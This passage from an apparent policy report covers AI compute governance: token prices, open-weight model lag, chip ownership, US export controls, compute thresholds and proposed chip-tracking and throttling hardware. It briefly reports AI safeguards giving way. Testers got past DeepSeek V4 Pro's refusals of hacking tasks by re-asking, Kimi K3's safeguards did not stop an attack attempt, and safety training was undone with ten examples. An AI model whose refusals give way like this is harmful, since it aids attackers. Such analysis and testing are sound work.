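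*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a similar split in the prices companies charge per token. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of model and every 1.55 years for the middle class, while flagship prices showed almost no steady decline. Even the fastest of these declines, about 1.9× a year, looks slow beside the other figures because the models in each class also improved, so customers got more for each token.

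Open-weight models also make some dangerous work cheap. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Cheaper chips cannot explain a 45-fold difference between models released within months of each other. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI competed for supply.

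### Who reaches a new ability first

Pilz and colleagues' distinction between the access effect and the performance effect helps explain why abilities can spread while the same companies stay ahead. They imagine three kinds of developer with constant budgets. With invented numbers, suppose training a model with some new ability costs $1 billion at first and the cost falls tenfold each year. A company with a $1 billion budget has the ability immediately, a company with $100 million gets it after a year, and a research group with $1 million gets it after three. By then the richest company's budget buys 1,000 times as much effective compute as it did at the start, and the company has probably found abilities that nobody else has.

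Leading AI developers have also increased their budgets faster than others and kept their best methods secret, which widens the gap between them. When the leaders' model weights are published or stolen, the gap closes at once, because the people who get the weights don't have to train anything.

Released models have appeared in the order this argument predicts. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. But the Chinese models have caught up faster than efficiency gains alone would suggest. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, Moonshot should have needed just over a year to match GPT-5. It came within two points on the index,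 well inside the margin of error, in less than six months.

Distillation may be part of the explanation. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling a model from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Tuning to public benchmarks could also make the lag look shorter than it is, and the estimate of GPT-5's compute could be wrong. If distillation matters a lot, restricting chips would lengthen the lag less than the access effect implies, and closed developers could lengthen it by making their models harder to copy. In that case, the followers would also slow down whenever the leaders did.

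### When a lead gives defenders time

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of how much protection this offered in mid-2026. The British institute and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never took control of the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

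The agencies also gave the models a simulated company network to attack, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. But it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to break into.

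The delay between the release of a closed model and an open-weight model with the same dangerous skill helps only defenders who can act before it ends. Suppose the delay is six months and a software company needs four months to find and repair the flaws in its software. The company would finish two months before the open-weight model appears, or five months before if the closed developer gave it access three months before release. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old equipment would not finish in time in either case.

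Security fixes can also help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Defenders who use AI to find more flaws therefore need to deliver fixes faster.

In some fields, even a long lead in AI may not help defend against misuse. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a weaker model designed. The developers who spend the most on compute are also not always the first to reach a dangerous capability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, and similar specialised models could help someone develop a biological weapon.

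### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026).

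Epoch AI gets these figures by dividing its estimates of chip sales among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. It puts a large minority of chips in a category called "Other". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that the figures do not show who uses the chips or which country they are in. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all their capacity from cloud companies, while Google and Meta use many of their own chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts.

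Epoch AI has separate estimates of how much capacity the leading developers used in December 2025, with 90% confidence intervals:

| Developer | Capacity used (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
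| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's main estimate of the world's working capacity at the time was 16 million, so the five developers used about 38% of it. That estimate assumes chips take three months to install. If they take six, working capacity was 12 million and the developers' share was about half. Contracts can change these shares quickly. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic.

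AI computing power is divided even more unequally among countries than among companies. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites data that put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in the United States and about 15% in China. China's share is higher here than the 5% estimated from chip sales, partly because these data come from a sample of known clusters. Gomes also cites a 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that only 30 countries had public cloud sites offering GPUs.

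A country's share of chips is a poor guide to how far behind its models are. Chinese developers stayed about seven months behind American ones with a small fraction of the computing capacity. The shortage may hurt them more when they try to serve many users or run many experiments at once. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

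### A smaller share of a larger stock

The five largest owners had 63% of world capacity at the start of 2024, so everyone else's share fell from 37% to 29% in less than two years. Their capacity still grew, because:

growth in an owner's capacity = growth in the world's stock × (new share ÷ old share)

The world's stock of computing power roughly tripled in 2025. Even if the whole fall in everyone else's share, from 37% to 29%, had happened that year, their capacity would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 (3 × 29 ÷ 37). When the total triples, an owner's computing power falls only if the owner loses more than two-thirds of its share.

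"Everyone else" includes xAI, large cloud companies and Chinese technology groups, so the average is a poor guide to what universities or small firms have bought, and some of them may have bought nothing.

Some risks depend on how much computing power someone has, and others depend more on their share of the total. Running a model that can already help with a cyberattack takes a fixed amount of computing power, however much others own. Relative capacity matters more in a contest, such as trading stocks or defending a network against other AI systems. A small owner whose computing power grows more slowly than its rivals' can therefore become more dangerous while becoming less able to compete.

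### The dispute over open release

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and safeguards built into the model offer little protection. Gomes cites Qi and colleagues (2024), who undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

Openness also has benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model it depends on. Outside researchers can study the weights directly, which some kinds of safety research require. Defenders also use these models. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.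 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models could make AI less safe by pushing users towards unmonitored services and foreign suppliers. Restrictions would also leave countries without many chips dependent on a few American and Chinese companies. As evidence, Gomes cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using AI tools their employer had banned. This shows that people get round restrictions, but those employees were using tools that already existed, and nobody can download weights that no developer has released. The argument is stronger against a ban in one country, since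 a developer elsewhere could publish a similar model.

Open weights also spread power less widely than their supporters sometimes suggest. A government that has downloaded Kimi K3 can use it internally without Moonshot's permission, but it still needs chips to serve millions of citizens and will probably rent them from one of the same large companies. It also depends on someone else to train the next model.

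The case for publishing weights is strongest when closed models have had the same abilities long enough for defenders to respond. It is weakest when a model would be the first to offer a skill that favours attackers, especially in biology, where a delay of a few months may achieve little. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models, because developers can still correct mistakes in a closed model after release. But the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks has so far covered some closed frontier models and no open ones, according to The Next Web.

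## The policy record: export controls and compute thresholds

Governments have tried to restrain AI through its hardware in two main ways. Export controls limit who can buy advanced chips, and compute thresholds impose legal duties on developers who train models with more than a set amount of compute. Neither policy can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so both have to take effect earlier, while someone is still gathering chips or planning a training run.

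### Why governments chose hardware

In 2024 Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the fullest case for governing AI through hardware, arguing that chips are easier to detect, count and withhold than data or algorithms. Chips can be withheld because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Besides TSMC and the three memory makers, these include Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, and the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over these companies can limit the supply to a whole country.

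The United States can influence even foreign firms because its export controls cover chips made abroad with American equipment or software, which in practice includes TSMC's. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period in which chipmaking is concentrated enough for this kind of control is getting shorter.

Much of the current debate uses terms from Sastry and colleagues' paper, but the policy came first. The first US chip rules came more than a year before the paper, and American and European officials had also settled on their compute thresholds before it appeared.

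### US chip rules since 2022

The first rules date from 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One of the tests was how fast a chip could communicate with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower links. The bureau concluded that these versions could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted chips.

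In October 2023 the United States removed the test of link speed between chips and set stricter performance limits. It also extended the controls to 43 more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chinese developers could still rent the same chips from foreign cloud companies. CSET expected officials to deal with this within about a year, but they took three.

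Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. It has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200, but it can read 4 terabytes per second from memory, slightly more than an H100. Since memory bandwidth often limits inference, the H20 was much better at running models than the legal measure of its performance suggested. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

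In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China if the US government received a 25% fee, according to JD Supra.

### How the law measures a chip

US rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as:

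TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200's speed as 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.75 trillion multiply-and-add steps:

TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

With 8-bit numbers the H200 does twice as many operations per second, but each counts for half as much, so the score is the same. A chip designer therefore can't change the score just by quoting the chip's speed in a different number format.

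The strictest controls apply to a data-centre chip if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The second test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in large numbers. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so the strictest controls apply. They don't apply to an older design that needs 800 square millimetres for the same TPP, because its density is 2.5.

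### What China can buy or rent

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the current terms for sales to China. The bureau reviews applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, and AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies with a TPP of 20,800. The bureau reviews applications for stronger chips with a presumption of denial.

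The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders. An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and military users are excluded. The total performance of the chips shipped to China may not exceed half the total that US customers have received of the same product. If US customers had received a million H200s, China could get up to 500,000.

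The bandwidth limit closes the gap that the H20 exposed, but it applies only to DRAM, which sits outside the processor, so it would not cover the much faster SRAM inside Nvidia's Groq 3. That chip's published speed implies a TPP of only about 9,800. Groq 3 is ineligible for the easier review only because the policy covers chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule came out in January 2026, two months before Nvidia presented the chip.

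In July the US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped these shipments and planned no more. The licensing policy is still in force, so sales remain legally possible.

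Two days after that announcement, the United States finally restricted rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The same requirement covers Macau and other places under US arms embargoes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is a combined TPP of 12 million. In H200s, that is:

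12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 758 H200s do about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s of useful work. They would take more than seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5, and over 50 years to match the estimated compute of Grok 4. The rule leaves enough compute for research and modest services but not for frontier training. It adds together data centres that operate as a linked whole, to stop companies from splitting a large cluster on paper. It is less clear how this would apply to sites that exchange only occasional updates, as in DiLoCo.

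The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt everywhere, even though the same chips can run other AI models. A data centre that later switches the chips to a restricted use needs a licence, but officials can enforce this only if they learn of the switch.

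On 29 November, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington would tighten export controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

### How many restricted chips have reached China?

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis has since found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

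A figure of 1.5 gigawatts would mean 750,000 chips if it includes servers and cooling, at about 2,000 watts per chip, or 1.5 million if it covers only the chips, at 1,000 watts each. Epoch AI's ownership estimates, which exclude smuggled chips, imply that Chinese companies had roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Many of the smuggled chips may be older and slower than an H100, but if SemiAnalysis is right, smuggling could have come close to doubling China's stock.

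Prosecutions provide firmer evidence of smuggling, but they cover much smaller quantities. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A court case can establish that particular shipments took place, but the number of cases depends heavily on how hard officials look, so a year with few prosecutions is weak evidence that little smuggling took place. Officials may also delay acting. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports to seven South-East Asian firms, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, reports suggest that officials had delayed the restrictions for months.

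### What did the controls change?

The controls have almost certainly left Chinese developers with fewer good chips than they would otherwise have bought. Nvidia repeatedly designed weaker chips to fit the limits, and when the rules allowed it to sell a stronger one, it soon sold billions of dollars' worth. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

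But American companies would probably have had far more computing power anyway, because they have spent so much more on it. China was also subsidising its own chip industry years before 2022. Rhodium Group describes the Chinese government as trying to do without US chips to become self-reliant, so Chinese policy, as well as American policy, may help explain why so few H200s were sold there in early 2026.

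The controls could also have opposite effects on Chinese chip production. Restrictions on equipment make it harder to manufacture advanced chips, while restrictions on Nvidia's products give Huawei customers it might not otherwise have had. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four, so they cannot show which effect is larger.

Rhodium Group has modelled how much enforcement might matter from now on. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, under two scenarios. In one, the US government lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces the controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

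| US policy | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Access through American cloud companies | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 17× | 5× |

Strict enforcement would more than triple the lead if Chinese factories struggle, but raise it by only about two-thirds if they do well. It would affect the lead sooner than Chinese factories could, doubling it from 6× to 12× in 2027. These figures are scenarios, not measurements, and Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course between the two policies is more likely than either.

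A lead in computing power is also worth less than it may appear, because software progress lets a follower catch up:

delay in years = log(ratio of compute) ÷ log(yearly software progress)

Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a sixfold compute disadvantage puts a follower about nine months behind, and doubling the disadvantage adds less than four months. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the sixfold disadvantage puts the follower about 20 months behind, and doubling the disadvantage adds nearly eight. Chinese frontier models lag by seven months on average, which is closer to the nine-month estimate, though distillation may have shortened the lag. The formula assumes that both sides devote the same share of their chips to their largest training runs.

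We therefore can't judge from the lag how well the controls have worked. It might have been shorter without the controls, or much longer if they had stopped smuggling and rentals. According to Tao, CNBC expects tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation to widen the gap through 2027. The November rule is already having some effect. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since then, by SemiAnalysis's count.

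A few extra months could reduce AI risk if the leading companies spent them on testing and safety research. Rhodium Group explains that Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls see slower AI development in China as a condition for the United States to slow its own. The extra months would improve safety much less if American companies used them to build stronger systems sooner, and export controls alone do not determine how companies use the time.

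### Compute thresholds in law

Export controls are based on the performance of chips, while compute thresholds are based on the FLOP used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold.

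In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a higher reporting threshold in October 2023. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about what 100,000 H100s can perform at 16-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

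Some states have since adopted the same threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot escape the law by moving work out of the main training run. New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, also uses 10²⁶.

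The choice between a threshold of 10²⁵ and one of 10²⁶ makes a large difference to which models are covered. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 is above both thresholds and GPT-5 is above only the European one, 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, is below both.

### How software progress erodes a fixed line

Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training today. If software progress is g-fold a year, the requirement after t years is:

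10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ

At 3× a year, two years of progress divide the requirement by nine, to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 10× a year they divide it by 100. The table also includes the ends of Ho's range, 2× and 50×.

| Yearly software progress | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10× | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
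| 50× | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 8 × 10²⁰ |

A threshold of 10²⁶ would stop covering new models with this capability almost immediately. The European threshold would cover them for one more year if the compute needed falls 10× a year, and for slightly more than two years if it falls 3× a year.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more and more models that are far from the frontier as training budgets grow and hardware gets cheaper. At the hypothetical price used earlier, 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million. If price-performance kept improving by 1.49× a year, the same run would cost less than $2 million in five years, which many small companies could afford.

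These two problems require opposite changes to the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. That would keep the duties on the largest developers, who are the most likely to encounter new dangers first. A government worried about a known danger, such as help with a cyberattack, would have to lower the threshold every year as training a model with that capability took less compute. A single threshold therefore can't serve both purposes for long. The AI Act allows for updates to its threshold but contains no formula for making them.

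### Does training compute predict risk?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work well. Smaller models often outperform larger ones from a year or two before. Better data, fine-tuning and access to outside tools can make a model more capable with little extra training compute. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using a risk index that includes measures other than compute.

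Specialised models support this criticism. AlphaFold was trained with about a thousandth of the compute set even by the revoked order's special limit for biological models. A threshold low enough to cover all models trained with that little compute would also cover a vast number of harmless ones.

Thresholds based on training compute also don't account for capabilities gained through longer inference. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the European threshold, and then let it write 100,000 tokens of reasoning for a hard problem instead of 1,000. The model might then solve problems it previously couldn't, with no change in its training compute. Each attempt would take 100 times as much computing, so fewer people could afford to use the model this way on a large scale. But a single successful attempt may be enough for some kinds of misuse, such as finding a serious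 software flaw.

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute thresholds as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look, then test those models to decide what precautions to require. Developers can estimate training compute before they start training, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. Training compute is also easy to calculate and harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. Heim and Koessler expect regulators to revise the threshold as technology changes.

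This defence answers much of Hooker's criticism, because a first filter does not have to measure risk accurately. But it still has to catch the dangerous models, and a model below the compute threshold may never be examined more closely. The filter works best for frontier developers, whose largest models are likely to show new abilities first. It often misses the smaller models that reproduce those abilities a few months later, so regulators would do better to test the strongest new open-weight models whatever their training compute.

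Any threshold also depends on an accurate count of the compute used. Ansari points out that the European and American rules have relied on developers' own figures, and that neither jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check those figures or detect unreported training runs.

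## Prototypes and proposals for monitoring AI chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or attached to a chip that reports, verifies or limits how the chip is used. With such mechanisms, regulators could rely less on what developers and chip sellers tell them.

To enforce a limit on training, such a mechanism would have to establish where a chip is, what kind of work it is doing and whether the rules permit that work. Outsiders can measure the chip's location. The kind of work is harder to establish, because the evidence is inside the data centre and the owner may want to keep it secret. Whether the rules permit the work can depend on the user's purpose, which no chip can detect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model searching a computer system for security flaws, where the computation is the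 same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Locating a chip by signal travel time

The leading method for checking location relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it has held since manufacture, and sends it back.
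3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.
4. The landmark converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

greatest distance = round-trip time × 200 ÷ 2

If a landmark server in Singapore receives a chip's signed reply 8 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away, assuming the signals travel through optical fibre. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster, at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would allow for up to 1,200 kilometres, which still rules out China. A slow reply proves much less about the chip's location, because a busy network can also cause the delay.

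IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged this method less precise than GPS but harder to fake. The main difficulty is deciding how much delay to tolerate. According to *5G CATS* (2026), every extra millisecond of tolerated delay lets a smuggler put about 100 kilometres of cable between the chip and where it is supposed to be. In its simulations of a 5G mobile network, replies that had not been relayed took between 27 and 57 milliseconds, a spread equivalent to 3,000 kilometres. A low-delay service cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, and the system then rejected every reply relayed over 300 kilometres.

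Legitimate chips sometimes reply late too. If the time limit allows for 99.9% of their replies and a landmark checks every hour, a legitimate chip will fail about once every six weeks. Erasing a chip's key after one failure would soon disable many legitimate chips, so *5G CATS* proposes suspending the chip's work until it passes another check.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested a timing-based location check on a real cloud computer. The check accepted the computer's true location, but it also accepted two of 11 false ones. One of the 169 probes that replied had the wrong registered location, so inspectors need to verify these landmarks' locations too.

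*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100. It estimates that the chip's control software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year. At $30,000 per chip, $12.5 million would buy about 400 H200s.

Nvidia now uses this method in its free Fleet Intelligence software. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, to run the software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software combines signal delays with data from the servers and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location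 Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date and that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A 20-mile margin is enough to distinguish Singapore from China but not always from Malaysia, which is across a narrow strait.

Nvidia's announcement also weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

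Timing checks work only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so they cannot track it in transit. They also depend on the chip's key staying secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel therefore tried to recognise GPUs by small physical differences between them. Their proof of concept was up to 100% accurate, but only in small tests.

The main alternative is to send inspectors. CSET researchers compared the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). The simulations relied on assumptions about smugglers' behaviour, which nobody has measured well. Owners can also deceive inspectors. Three men linked to the server maker Super Micro were indicted in 2026 for allegedly putting serial-number stickers on non-working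 replicas to hide that the real servers had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald, who describe the case, suggest asking owners at random to deliver a particular chip to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours.

### Recording what a chip does

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that even a perfect location check would not stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in Singapore. It notes that a GPU there could be serving an American firm or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. To tell these uses apart, a regulator needs to know who is using the chip and for what.

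Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much power. Ansari reports that software given this kind of data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, across ten types of model. But false alarms can outnumber correct ones when training is rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind, it will correctly flag 95 jobs and wrongly flag 495, so more than four in five alarms will be false. Nobody has systematically tested the software against users who disguise their work.

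Signed records would provide stronger evidence. In one proposal, the chips would help to document a training run as follows:

1. At regular intervals, the chip's control software saves a copy of the model's weights and notes which data comes next.
2. It calculates a short digital fingerprint of the copy, signs it and stores it where the developer cannot change it.
3. An inspector later picks some intervals at random.
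4. Trusted computers repeat the training for those intervals, and the inspector compares the results with the fingerprints.

Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 50 of them. If the inspector repeats ten, which adds 1% to the computing bill, there is a 60% chance of missing all the false ones. Repeating 50 adds 5% and reduces that chance to about 7%. Ansari classes this method as research because nobody has yet made it both secure and efficient. The H100 has a protected mode that can sign reports about its own work, but Ansari found it better suited to checks on single chips than to a training run across thousands.

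A developer could also leave a secret training run out of the records. An inspector could check for this by comparing the total recorded work with what the chips could have done. But training runs normally fall well short of peak performance, so a large gap could come from either a secret run or ordinary idle time.

### A second processor to check the first

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A manufacturer would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would handle everything going in or out. The guarantee processor could count operations and sign a statement such as "this model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train" without revealing the exact figure or the model's design. If someone tried to open the case, sensors would erase the keys and could permanently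 disable the AI chip.

The owner could use the guarantee processor only to prove claims, or governments could require the processor to block forbidden work. For example, it might stop a very large training run that doesn't have a current licence. It could also encrypt a model's weights so that they work only on approved chips, which would let a developer sell access abroad without giving the buyer a usable copy. Owners might have to install an update every three months to keep the chip running.

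In April 2025 this was a design on paper. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security. There are no measured error rates, and Ansari notes that nobody has published how much routing all the data through a second processor would slow the chip.

A rival design spreads thousands of tiny locks across the AI chip itself, each of which needs regular authorisation to keep working. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that locks this small leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

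### Slowing a chip while it works

Shutting down a chip also stops harmless work, so an operator may hesitate to do it on weak evidence. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, instead propose slowing AI work by restricting the chip's internal memory. They tested the idea in a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100, but nobody has built a chip with this mechanism.

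The simulation covered both phases of inference, processing the prompt (prefill) and writing the answer (decode). The table shows the loss of speed at the most severe setting, which was an eighth of the normal capacity or rate, or eight times the normal delay. The cache is a small, fast memory on the chip, shared by all the chip's processing units.

| Restriction | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode |
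|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 80% | 3% |
| Slower replies from the cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer replies per second from the cache | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to the memory inside each processing unit | 63% | 17% |

No single restriction greatly slowed both phases, so a chip would need at least two to slow both. An 80% cut would slow an agent from 100 tokens per second to 20. A supervisor who would otherwise have 100 seconds to stop it would then have more than eight minutes.

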